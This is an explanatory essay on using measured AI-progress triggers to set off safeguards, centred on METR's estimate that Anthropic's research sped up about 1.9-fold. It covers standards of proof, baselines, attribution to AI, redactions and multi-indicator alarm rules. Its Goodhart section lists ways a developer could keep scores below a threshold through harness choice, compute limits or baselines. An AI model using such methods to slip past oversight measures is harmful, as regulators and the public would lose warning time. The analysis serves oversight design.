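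A trigger is a measured result that, by prior agreement, sets off a stated action. Using one avoids relying on a proxy for capability. The rule applies sooner if progress is fast and doesn't force anyone to act early if progress is slow. However, someone has to run a test that can still measure capability at the relevant level, publish the result honestly and leave enough time to respond.

### Anthropic's threshold

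Anthropic's promise of stronger security and monitoring depends on how fast its models improve. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions for triggering it, as of the version that took effect in July. Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's contribution caused the increase, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

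The pace of AI progress is worth monitoring because safeguards take time to build. If the pace doubles, models improve as much during an 18-month safeguard project as they used to in three years. But confirming a change in pace also takes time. During a six-month wait to see whether the doubling lasts, models improve as much as they used to in a year.

The only detailed outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, examining internal data and holding about 15 interviews. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's own index had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all the evidence, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and wouldn't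 have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty.

An estimate of 1.9 doesn't settle whether the pace has passed 2. If the interval keeps the same proportions, a rule that acts as soon as the upper end passes 2 would trigger at an estimate of about 1.4, while a rule that waits for the lower end to pass 2 would need an estimate of about 2.5. The standard of proof can therefore matter more than the threshold, and if a trigger doesn't specify one, whoever reads the result has to choose it. That choice can also depend on the relative harm of acting too early or too late. If acting too late would do four times as much harm as acting too early, it makes sense to act at a 20% chance that the pace has passed the threshold.

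Anthropic's own statements left room for interpretation. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

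Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have met it already. On 9 November, Anthropic published a safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it stated that this model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

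Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. The word "expect" in the first condition makes this possible. It lets Anthropic start on safeguards before it has conclusive measurements. But the trigger then depends partly on a private forecast, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has acted too late.

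### What could make the 1.9 too high or too low

Any such speed-up multiple depends on the earlier period used for comparison. Suppose Anthropic's index now rises by 30 points a year. That is 1.9 times an earlier pace of 16 points a year, 1.5 times a pace of 20, and 2.1 times a pace of 14. METR warns that growth in Anthropic's index before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look too large. But if AI was already helping noticeably during 2025, the earlier pace was too fast to serve as Anthropic's baseline, and the true multiple is higher.

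Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would weaken the case that Anthropic has sped up so much, while the second would mainly make the comparison with other companies less useful.

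The estimate also depends on which models are included. Adding newer, unreleased ones raised it from 1.7 to 1.9. The Indian Express reports that three of these, which METR knew as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. A regulator who could test only public models would have got a lower figure and seen the change later. If a trigger is meant to give warning, whoever measures it needs access to unreleased models.

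The estimate covers "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani contrast these with messy tasks that are harder to define. If half of the abilities that matter were improving 1.9 times as fast as before and the other half only 1.3 times as fast, the average would be 1.6. But a sceptic can't simply lower the figure, because METR also found signs that the index had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

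The largest disagreement is over the cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic. But the economists Imas and Garicano point to rising inputs, which could still include data, staff and the computing power researchers use for experiments.

Cotra's article makes it possible to work out how much AI would have to contribute. Let s be the part of the old growth rate that came from better methods and c the part that came from training compute. If c stays the same while total growth doubles, growth from better methods has to rise from s to 2s + c, so it must be

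2 + c/s

times as fast as before. This is 2.5 if compute contributed half as much as better methods, and 3 if it contributed equally. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and their computing power for experiments matter equally, so that the pace of discovery rises with the square root of their product. To triple the pace through labour alone, AI would have to make the researchers nine times as productive. She allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to around ten because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

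Ten is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which Cotra finds surprising. The agreement is weak support, since METR considers those reports very weak evidence. The calculation also attributes to AI any speed-up that other inputs don't explain. If computing power for experiments had grown to three times the level implied by its old trend, AI would need to make researchers three times as productive rather than nine. Outsiders can't check which figure is closer, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI.

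If progress is now twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. Cotra thinks an 80% share is enough to meet the threshold. The company's wording, as she summarises it, doesn't specify how much of the increase AI must account for.

For a government preparing a safeguard, how fast AI capabilities are improving is more urgent than why. If the pace doubled entirely because of spending, the doubling would not meet Anthropic's threshold, but the government would have just as little time to prepare. The cause becomes important when officials estimate how long the faster pace will last.

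### Redactions and incentives

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the decision to redact most of METR's key evidence. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, which would add to the risks that worried METR.

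This is a real conflict because publishing the evidence could shorten the lead time the trigger is meant to protect. Giving the full report to officials in confidence would reduce it. Zvi backs a suggestion by journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. The public would still have to trust someone, but no longer only the company and an evaluator that depends on the company for access.

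A second difficulty comes from the trigger. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once officials use them to control something. Goodhart's law, as usually stated today, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Companies already tune their models to get high benchmark scores, which they advertise. If a high score also brings new duties, a company has a reason to want a low one. Without cheating, it can test with a simple harness, allow less computing time, or choose an earlier period for comparison that makes recent progress look ordinary. With estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, someone who chose the analysis after seeing the results could land on either side of 2. Developers can also avoid compute thresholds by stopping training just below the limit.

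METR concluded that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The understatement is consistent with an incentive to stay below the threshold, but doesn't prove one. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and a company doing so may want investors to know how fast it is improving and may fear lawsuits if it omits a known risk.

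Agreeing on the analysis before anyone sees the data would remove much of this freedom. So would letting outsiders run the tests with questions the company has never seen. But outsiders have incentives too. METR accepts no payment from Anthropic but uses its models for free, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One member of its team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

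### Several indicators and a rule for combining them

Relying on one measure is risky even when nobody manipulates it. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Most of its tests for this capability were saturated, so the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed, on the original evidence alone, with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It came to agree because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR recommended larger surveys and more early-warning indicators.

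Different kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so an error in one need not affect the others. Benchmarks give results quickly, but their tasks are tidier than real work. Field trials are closer to real work, but the models they test are old by the time the trials finish. Companies' usage data, such as OpenAI's records of its agents' tasks, are recent and realistic, though the companies control them. Incidents can reveal abilities that no one thought to test, as the attack on Hugging Face did, but only after something has gone wrong.

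The usual objection to using many indicators is that everyone can pick the one they like. For example, Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch's index, while on Anthropic's index it represented about six months of progress in two. He prefers Anthropic's index because he thinks it contains more of the coding work that would speed up AI research. Someone who cares more about mathematics could reasonably choose Epoch's. Readers face a similar choice with Epoch AI's comparison of four measures, three of which showed acceleration.

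A simple probability example shows that the objection is serious but can be answered. Suppose there are four independent indicators, each of which gives a warning 70% of the time when a danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't.

| Rule | Alarm when the danger is real | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator on its own | 70% | 10% |
| Any one of four | 99% | 34% |
| At least two of four | 92% | 5% |
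| At least three of four | 65% | 0.4% |
| All four | 24% | 0.01% |

If people can choose an indicator after seeing the results, an alarmist will find one that signals danger 34% of the time when there is none, and a sceptic will find at least one reassuring indicator 76% of the time when the danger is real. But a government that commits in advance to act when any two indicators signal danger will catch more real dangers and respond to fewer false ones than if it relied on a single indicator.

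Real indicators are less independent than this. Two benchmarks may share the same coding tasks, and a company's usage data and test scores may both reflect how it prefers to present itself. If all four indicators were always right or wrong together, they would be no better than one. A government could partly address this by requiring that at least one of the two alarms come from outside the company.

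A rule that requires alarms from two of four indicators would also have to allow for delay. If two of the indicators are field trials that take a year, the rule will in practice depend on the other two. A government could start cheap preparations, such as drafting a law and training inspectors, after a single alarm, and wait for a second before imposing costs that are hard to reverse.
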